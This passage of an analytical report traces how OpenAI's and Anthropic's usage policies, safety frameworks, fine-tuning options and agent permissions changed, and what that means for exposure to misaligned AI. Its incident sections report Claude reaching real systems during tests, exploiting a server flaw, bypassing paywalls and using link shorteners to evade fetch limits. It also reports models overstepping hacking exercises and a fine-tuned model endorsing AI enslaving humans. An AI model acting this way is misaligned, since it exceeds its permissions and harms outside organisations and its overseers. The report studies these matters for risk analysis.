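OpenAI later reintroduced a restriction. Its *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October 2025, prohibits national security and intelligence uses "without our review and approval". The current version adds law enforcement to that list. Military customers therefore went from a ban, to rules that didn't mention them, to a requirement for permission. This requirement is stricter than the rules it replaced, but it also gives them a recognised way to get access.

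### The changes of November 2026

OpenAI published its latest revision on 21 October 2026 and put it into effect 30 days later. OpenAI now requires prior approval for model-access intermediaries, meaning services that let other people use its models directly. A company that builds a model into its own product doesn't need approval. OpenAI had dropped advance review for all developers four years earlier, and has now restored it for a small group whose customers it cannot easily see.

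OpenAI's 2025 policy required human review when a customer automated "high-stakes decisions" in sensitive areas such as medicine, housing and credit. OpenAI now requires it for high-stakes actions, which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights or safety. Under the old wording, a customer could argue that an agent submitting a form or moving money was carrying out a decision someone else had made. The new wording weakens that argument. If customers comply, a person will check more of the actions through which a misaligned agent could do harm.

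OpenAI also set out detailed limits on using its models to train substitutes for them. Customers may not use the models to write training data, grade another model's answers or select examples for it to learn from. OpenAI's stated reason is that training on its outputs can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. The 2025 usage policy had no such section, but OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) calls it a clarification of "existing restrictions", and the policy refers to related terms in customers' service agreements. A reader who compares only the two usage policies could therefore mistake a rule copied from another document for a new one.

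Some of the revised rules are looser. In 2025 OpenAI prohibited customers from using its models for personalised advice in licensed fields such as law and medicine unless a qualified professional was involved. It now prohibits building or offering tools that give such advice to others, so the rule no longer covers people who ask on their own behalf. OpenAI also says it may exempt particular partners from some of its rules, case by case. It does not commit to publishing these exemptions, so their number could grow without any further change to the written policy.

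Over the longer term, bans on particular content have mostly lasted. When OpenAI removed the GPT-3 waiting list in November 2021, it listed nine kinds of prohibited content. Five years later, it still prohibits seven of them in similar terms: harassment, violence, self-harm, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. Hate now appears in the policy only in connection with violence. OpenAI has dropped its general ban on adult content but still prohibits sexual content involving minors and non-consensual material. It had banned adult content in 2021 because its filters couldn't reliably tell harmful from acceptable uses.

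Mandatory approval before launch lasted about two years, much less time than most of these bans. But it reduced exposure more than any other rule, because a ban on a specific use, such as spam, still lets a customer give the model any amount of other work.

### Safety frameworks and their conditions on rivals

In addition to usage policies, which bind customers, several developers have written frameworks to bind themselves, including conditions under which they would hold back a model. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

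Anthropic originally described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. But even the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version made this exception much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

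Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, describes three situations in which rivals' conduct affects Anthropic's obligations.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
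| Strong evidence shows that all competitors that have, or will soon have, highly capable models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

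"Highly capable" is a demanding threshold. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Below that threshold, Anthropic has no commitment to delay in either of the first two situations. It also has no commitment to delay if a rival has a highly capable model with weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to it.

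Williams and Freund argue that the earlier exception made Anthropic's commitments conditional all along. Before the revision, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which Anthropic expects to be common. In that situation, the duty to pause still applied under the old policy, but Anthropic has no duty to delay under the new one.

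Anthropic (2026) argued that one company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards alone. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* treated the revision as a weakening, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund were more sympathetic. They stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in use, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If they are right, a risk model that fully credited the old commitment gave it too much credit even before February.

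Anthropic also changed a requirement that dealt directly with misaligned behaviour. Under the previous version of its policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that identified the main misalignment risks and explained how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold and promised instead to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, covering its models' propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. Regular reports may well be more informative than a single document triggered by a disputed threshold, but Anthropic no longer has to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level when a model reaches that capability.

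OpenAI and Google DeepMind also account for other developers' actions in their frameworks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to reduce its safeguards if it confirmed that another developer had released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The reduction could not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI would have to announce it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not set conditions like OpenAI's.

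All three companies have therefore made some of their safeguards depend on what the others do. If one company releases a dangerous model with weak protection, the others may loosen theirs at the same time. A risk model that treats the companies' restrictions as independent would understate the chance of several lapsing together.

### Looser, tighter or replaced

The table classifies the main changes and gives their likely effect on exposure to misaligned behaviour.

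| Date | Change | Direction | Effect on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2022 | OpenAI lets applications launch without waiting for approval | Looser | More applications, sooner |
| 9 November 2022 | OpenAI replaces registration with monitoring | Substitution | No limit before use |
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on military use by name | Looser | Adds sensitive users |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic lets access controls and monitoring replace intensive testing of safeguards for trusted users | Substitution | Fewer users, with fewer safeguards |
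| By 29 October 2025 | OpenAI requires approval for national security uses | Tighter | Limits some sensitive use |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general commitment to pause | Looser | Makes early release more likely |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic replaces the affirmative case with Risk Reports | Substitution | None directly |
| 20 November 2026 | OpenAI requires approval for intermediaries | Tighter | May slow indirect access |
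| 20 November 2026 | OpenAI extends human review from high-stakes decisions to actions | Tighter | Less unsupervised agent use |
| 20 November 2026 | OpenAI provides for exemptions for chosen partners | Looser | Depends on the exemptions |

The table lists four changes that loosened policy, three that tightened it and three substitutions, but they vary greatly in size. The 2022 changes affected every developer who used OpenAI's API, while approval for intermediaries affects only a few companies.

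Anthropic requires intensive attempts to defeat its safeguards before it opens a model to the public, but under its October 2024 policy revision it could instead rely on access controls and monitoring for trusted users. A short list of users reduces exposure, but it is also the reason those users can have weaker safeguards, so a risk model shouldn't credit both the short list and the full set of public safeguards.

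### Counting changes and checking compliance

Automated trackers can find policy changes that companies don't announce, but they also count edits that don't change any rules. ConductAtlas (2026) has monitored OpenAI's usage policies since 11 May 2026, comparing each version with the last and counting the sentences that differ. It recorded changes on 23 May, 25 June, 29 June, 26 July and 29 July, with six modified sentences in total. None changed a rule, and most came from the language menu. ConductAtlasLabelled the 26 July entry "acceptable use change" even though the text before and after was identical. Someone who counted these entries as rule changes would get five in 11 weeks instead of zero.

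Counting versions of a document can understate how long its restrictions last. Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, so the average version lasted 128 days. But the general commitment to pause remained through three of those revisions and lasted 889 days. To estimate how long a restriction will last, an analyst should track the individual clause, noting when it first appeared and when its meaning changed.

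Companies also differ in how much warning they give. OpenAI published its November rules 30 days before they took effect. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its framework on or before the day it takes effect. Its board approves the new version first, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. A risk assessment that relies on a clause in that framework could be out of date the day outsiders learn of the change.

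A company may not follow a clause even while it remains in place. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, and left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. Its new policy relaxed two of the rules it had missed, extending the deadline to six months and replacing the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement.

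Outside checks could make such reports more reliable. Anthropic now promises to commission a third party about once a year to review whether it followed its main procedures, such as publishing its Risk Reports. The review will not assess whether the models in those reports were safe enough to release.

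## How fine-tuning, tools and agent access have widened use

A company can widen what its models do by adding a product feature, without changing its usage policy. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune its models since 2021, though it has begun to withdraw that option. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given models browsers and command lines, then reduced how often a person must approve what the models do with them, and agents' permissions have kept growing.

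### Fine-tuning

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3 to its API customers in December 2021, a month after it dropped the waiting list. It added GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023 and GPT-4o in August 2024. Customers supplied example prompts with the answers they wanted. OpenAI's developer *Changelog* lists later methods. In December 2024 OpenAI added preference fine-tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On 7 May 2025 it launched reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The customer supplies only a grader that scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Because the customer does not specify how to reach a high score, the model can learn to do so in ways the customer would not want.

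OpenAI quickly retreated from self-serve fine-tuning. The software company Tessl notes that OpenAI's 2025 guide for businesses made fine-tuning one of its seven main lessons. On 22 April 2026, a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) still told a customer that "fine-tuning itself is not being removed". Fifteen days later, OpenAI told customers that it was closing the self-serve fine-tuning service.

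OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out how the company is phasing out new fine-tuning. From 7 May 2026, only organisations that had already fine-tuned a model could start new training. From 2 July, they also needed to have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. New training ends for all organisations on 6 January 2027. Customers already had fewer models to choose from. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer listed only the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini as available, all from April 2025. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model for shutdown on 23 October.

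Customers can keep using a model they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires its base model, so this exposure will shrink gradually after January. Anyone can still fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

Fine-tuning increases exposure by making a model useful for work it previously did badly. It can also change the hazard rate, because the customer runs a version of the model that the developer never tested. Betley, Tan and colleagues showed how large the change can be in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

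In a control experiment, the researchers trained a model on similar flawed code but changed the prompts so that the user requested the code for a security class. This model gave almost no misaligned answers, so flawed code alone does not explain the result. The 20% is not a hazard rate, because the researchers picked questions that drew out striking answers, a wider set of questions produced a lower rate, and the answers were only text. But a customer could accidentally cause this kind of change by fine-tuning a model on carelessly chosen examples.

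Moving a small share of tasks to fine-tuned models can nearly double expected harm, even if total use doesn't change. Suppose customers give a model 50 million tasks a month, and it takes one harmful action per million tasks, or 50 a month. If 1% of those tasks move to fine-tuned versions with a hazard rate 100 times higher, those 500,000 tasks would be expected to cause 50 harmful actions and the rest 49.5, for a total of 99.5.

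### From plugins to unattended agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, separately from how capable it is. In the main changes since 2023, developers have usually chosen to allow more autonomy.

| Date | Step | Permission added | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins and browsing | Read web pages and call outside services | Users turned on each plugin, and the model chose when to call it |
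| January 2025 | Operator, OpenAI's browser agent | Click, type and submit forms on websites | Users approved significant steps, such as orders |
| February–April 2025 | Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex | Edit files and run commands on a user's computer | Users approved actions by default |
| February 2026 | Hosted shell in OpenAI's API | Run commands on OpenAI's computers, with network access | Left to the customer's developers |
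| March 2026 | Auto mode in Claude Code | None | Users could choose an automated check instead |
| August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default | None | Automated check, unless users choose otherwise |
| September 2026 | Computer use in OpenAI's Agents API | Complete tasks in a browser that OpenAI hosts | The customer's application handles approval of websites |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled automations in the Agents API | Start tasks at set times, including follow-ups the agent schedules itself | Developers turn the feature on |
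| 30 October 2026 | Automatic review in the Agents API | None | A model can approve or deny requests, if developers turn this on |

OpenAI designed its 2023 browsing tool only to fetch pages, so the model could not submit forms. Less than two years later, its Operator agent filled in forms for users, though it asked before placing an order and handed control back to them to enter passwords.

OpenAI also made it possible for more customers to have a model operate a computer. In March 2025, developers had to use a separate preview model for this. A year later, OpenAI built the ability into GPT-5.4, its main model for professional work. Companies that build applications on the API now largely decide whether a person approves each action, so an analyst can't tell from OpenAI's documentation whether anyone does.

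OpenAI has also added protections. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it introduced a misalignment monitor that can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review. The monitor runs while the agent works and does not delay its actions, so the agent could finish a harmful action before the monitor reacts.

### How users relax approvals

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each command and file change. Users could turn these prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

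Anthropic hadn't changed its rule, so a risk model that recorded only the default would have missed a doubling in unapproved work as users gained experience. Some of the difference may arise because people who use an agent hundreds of times trusted it more from the start. The effect on exposure is the same either way. If the number of sessions and the share without approval both double, the number of unapproved sessions quadruples.

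Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting when needed. That can work well for a slow mistake, but it can't stop a harmful command that takes a second to run, and it doesn't help when nobody is watching.

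The approvals that remain may not be much of a safeguard either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of prompts, and warned of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. To test users' attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command.

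The testers refused only 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which uses a classifier (a model trained to sort safe actions from dangerous ones), blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers were working in a specially built environment, so they had less to lose than someone working on their own code. But that can't easily explain why the share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

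People can also defer to an agent on larger decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an agent that Anthropic had randomly assigned to favour one option. They chose that option 86% of the time, although the agent's preference was unrelated to which option was better. Claude Code users, however, reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Deciding on a few plans may therefore give more protection than deciding on hundreds of single commands.

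By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything, and the share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

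Anthropic then changed its own rule, making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week. In auto mode, a classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

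Auto mode's effect on the hazard rate depends on what each user did before. It removes a good check for users who read every prompt carefully, but adds one for those who had turned the prompts off. In Anthropic's experiment, people let through 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. If real misbehaviour resembled those commands, agents could do almost eight times as much work under auto mode before more dangerous commands got through than under human review.

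Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. In an example Anthropic gave from its own staff's use, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

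### The suspension of internet access in tests

Incidents can also lead a company to take permissions away. On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

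The halt to internal tests was brief, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Anthropic then built a classifier that blocks a model's action if the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its systems, Fortune (2026) reported.

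The second reversal followed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it suspended live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

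Anthropic imposed this suspension because of what its model had done unprompted, whereas most of the access limits in the case histories were responses to possible misuse by people. The suspension covered only evaluations and did not change customers' access. Thirteen days later, Anthropic announced the wider use of auto mode. Customers account for far more agent work than evaluations do, so the suspension probably removed little of the total exposure. It may also have made the hazard rate harder to measure, because tests without the live web provide less evidence of how a model behaves there.

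Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A risk model that assumed those limits held would have understated what Claude could reach.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, made a similar change and no longer enables internet access by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a hacking exercise, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

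### How fast use has grown

At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the company's figures with those from the 2023 conference, 23 months earlier. Weekly ChatGPT users had risen from 100 million to 800 million, and API traffic from 300 million tokens a minute to 6 billion. To turn growth over a number of months into a yearly rate, raise it to the power of 12 divided by that number. API traffic grew 20-fold in 23 months, so:

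**yearly growth = 20^(12/23) ≈ 4.8**

The table applies the same formula to other measures.

| Measure | Growth | Period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 8-fold | 23 months | 3.0-fold |
| Tokens through OpenAI's API | 20-fold | 23 months | 4.8-fold |
| Length of the longest Claude Code turns | 1.8-fold | About 3.3 months | 8.5-fold |
| Code commits per Anthropic engineer | 5-fold | 6 months | 25-fold |

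The last two rates come from short periods and might not have lasted a full year. Claude Code's 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Growth in long unattended runs matters most for some kinds of misbehaviour, but a risk model that applied the 8.5-fold rate to all use would greatly exaggerate overall growth.

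The longest turns lengthened smoothly, with no jump when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that users were giving its models less freedom than the models could handle. If so, exposure can keep growing for some time even if models don't improve and rules don't loosen.

The figure for commits (saved changes to code) comes from Anthropic's study of its own staff, which Fortin (2026) summarises in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*. The 25-fold rate is a poor guide to customers' exposure because Anthropic's engineers are unusually heavy users and commits measure output. By August 2026, agents that employees had started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked.

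The same study found that the agent was idle for about 80% of an interactive session, waiting for a person to answer. Counting whole sessions as agent-hours would therefore overstate the agent's working time about fivefold. If agents needed fewer answers, their working time could rise sharply with no change in the number or length of sessions.

Anthropic reports that the share of projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

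### What usage figures miss

Token counts don't measure what a model is permitted to do. A model might use a million tokens to summarise novels or to reconfigure a company's servers. Token use can also rise because a company has made its agents safer, since some safeguards use tokens themselves. OpenAI charges for the extra tokens its automatic review uses, and Anthropic's auto mode uses extra tokens each time the agent calls a tool.

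Anthropic's investigations show how much a model's permissions can change its apparent hazard rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or one per 120 million. In the UK institute's exercise, the model had internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards were off, and it overstepped in about one run in five. The incidents differed in severity, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model little chance to do this kind of harm.

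Company totals also rarely separate restricted access from open access. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biology research, only to approved organisations, but Altman's figures covered all API traffic. Anthropic's data on turn length and automatic approval cover interactive sessions, so they leave out agents that run with no user present. Without separate figures, an outside analyst can't tell whether a restricted model accounts for a tenth or a thousandth of a company's agent work.

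Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts off, so it must already record which permission mode each session uses. It could improve on that figure by publishing agent-hours for each mode every quarter, which would let outsiders track the kind of exposure that matters most for misaligned behaviour.

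## Why companies lift restrictions

Companies may lift restrictions for several reasons, which lead to different predictions. The usual explanation is commercial pressure, meaning that a company lifts a restriction because it is losing customers to rivals. Axios explained Anthropic's revised safety policy this way in early 2026, writing that AI companies were loosening guardrails in a race to be first. A company may also lift a restriction because it has learned that the restriction did little good, because a better safeguard can replace it, because people can already get a similar model elsewhere, or because it has more computing capacity.

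| Explanation | When limits should end | Which limits should go first |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | After a rival's launch, or when the company falls behind | Those that cost the most sales |
| Evidence that the limit was unnecessary | After a study or a period of observed use | Those that prevented little harm, whatever they cost |
| Better safeguards | When the replacement passes its tests | Those whose purpose the replacement can serve |
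| Similar models elsewhere | Soon after a comparable model appears | Those on abilities that others now offer |
| End of a capacity shortage | When new computers arrive or models become cheaper to run | Limits on volume |

Dates alone seldom show whether competition led a company to lift a restriction. If rivals launch an important model once a month on average, at random times, there is a 63% chance that at least one launch falls in the 30 days before any given restriction ends. Most restrictions would therefore end soon after a rival's launch even if competition had no effect on the decision to lift them.

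### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

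Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so:

**s = μ / (e × n)**, or complete safety if this comes to more than 1

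The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 1, and adds the case in which every team knows every capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Chance of disaster, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In this model, the risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises when teams know more about each other's progress, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. The risk falls as μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, increases.

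These results assume a single race with one winner, in which teams choose their level of safety once and every precaution slows them down. Access limits only partly fit these assumptions. A company that restricts access to a finished model loses revenue, but its research slows only if that revenue would have funded it. Companies also release models every few months and can respond to one another.

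*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such responses. In its model, two firms continually adjust how fast they advance, while safety improves at a fixed speed. When the leading firm's capability exceeds the safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by changing alone). If the risk is high, restraint is the only equilibrium, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible.

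In this model, firms hold back when the danger is greatest, but only because they know about the danger and would suffer from it themselves. A harm that falls mainly on the public gives them much less reason to hold back. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities usually increases the risk, but the teams in their model could not respond to one another over time.

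Even a company without rivals would have some reason to hurry, because restricting a model for a month means giving up a month of sales. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of competition from that of discounting, the preference for earlier returns.

Experimental evidence is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people raced in pairs. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and brought a larger immediate payoff, but increased the player's risk of a setback at the end. The researchers expected safer play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. In an exploratory analysis, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 90%. The evidence about falling behind was weaker, reaching statistical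 significance in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Every pair raced under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition.

### Promises that become costly to keep

A company can also break a promise when no new rival or evidence has appeared. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes this problem for governments. Suppose it is best that nobody builds houses on a flood plain, so the government announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere. But once there are houses on the plain, the best policy is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build there anyway, and the government pays for the defences.

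Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan that is best at the start stops being best later, even though the planner's aims haven't changed. Kydland and Prescott showed why with two periods. A planner who chooses afresh in the second period takes the first period as given, and so leaves out part of the calculation:

**omitted effect = influence of the later policy on earlier decisions × value of changing those decisions**

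The fresh choice matches the original plan only if this effect is zero.

The same reasoning applies to a promise to restrict dangerous models. Suppose the promise brings a company $100 million in benefits, such as easier recruitment and more trust from regulators, and keeping it will later cost $60 million in lost sales. The promise is worth making, but once the company has the benefits, it gains by breaking the promise unless the lost trust and other penalties would cost it more than $60 million. The incentive to break the promise grows with the value of the restricted model.

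This argument assumes that others act on the promise before the company must keep it, that they can't take the benefits back, and that nothing binds the company. Kydland and Prescott also assumed that people could partly predict later policy. If people can, they will discount a promise that the company will have reason to break, and a risk model should too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) stresses that the problem doesn't come from reacting to unforeseen events. The argument therefore doesn't cover a company that lifts a limit because of new evidence.

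Governments responded to the problem partly by making central banks more independent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a comparable arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would make the trust a weaker constraint than an independent central bank.

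### Evidence for competition

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports a current tester's complaint that the company should be growing more cautious. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the work. All three articles retell the same report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

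Cutting a model's testing from six months to one week can also let the public use it about 25 weeks sooner. The articles link the cuts to OpenAI's race with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI, which is plausible. But a small update may need less testing than GPT-4 did, and automated tests can save time, so the shorter duration alone doesn't show why OpenAI made the cuts.

Company leaders have said that rivals affect their choices. Axios reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has warned of "race conditions" that lead to reckless decisions. One of Anthropic's commitments to delay now depends on whether it has a significant lead. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI capabilities development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. However, Mowshowitz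 interprets Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own AI development.

Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion. The company has enough cash to survive the next quarter without lifting a limit, but it needs fast growth to pay for the computing capacity. Investor filings are still weak evidence about any particular limit, because companies use them to list everything that might go wrong. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic warning in its filing that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have circumvented them before. The warning shows that Anthropic knew of the weakness, but doesn't explain why it released a model.

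Anthropic has also kept limits that cost it business. In February 2026 it refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated it a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Hours after the Pentagon's response, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, but Anthropic still kept its limits. Anthropic's app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart, so refusing may have won it some customers.

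OpenAI and Anthropic moved in opposite directions in September 2026, when both were preparing to sell shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but initially limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. After customers complained, Anthropic made its filters less likely to intervene, promising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users.

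Customer demand clearly influenced Anthropic's change. But the company had said in June that the filters were too broad and that it would narrow them as soon as possible. If the mix of requests stayed the same, an 85% cut in interventions could keep every justified one only if no more than 15% of the originals were justified. For a 60% cut, the limit is 40%. Without knowing the share of false alarms, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic made the filters more accurate or merely weaker.

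### Evidence that a limit was unnecessary

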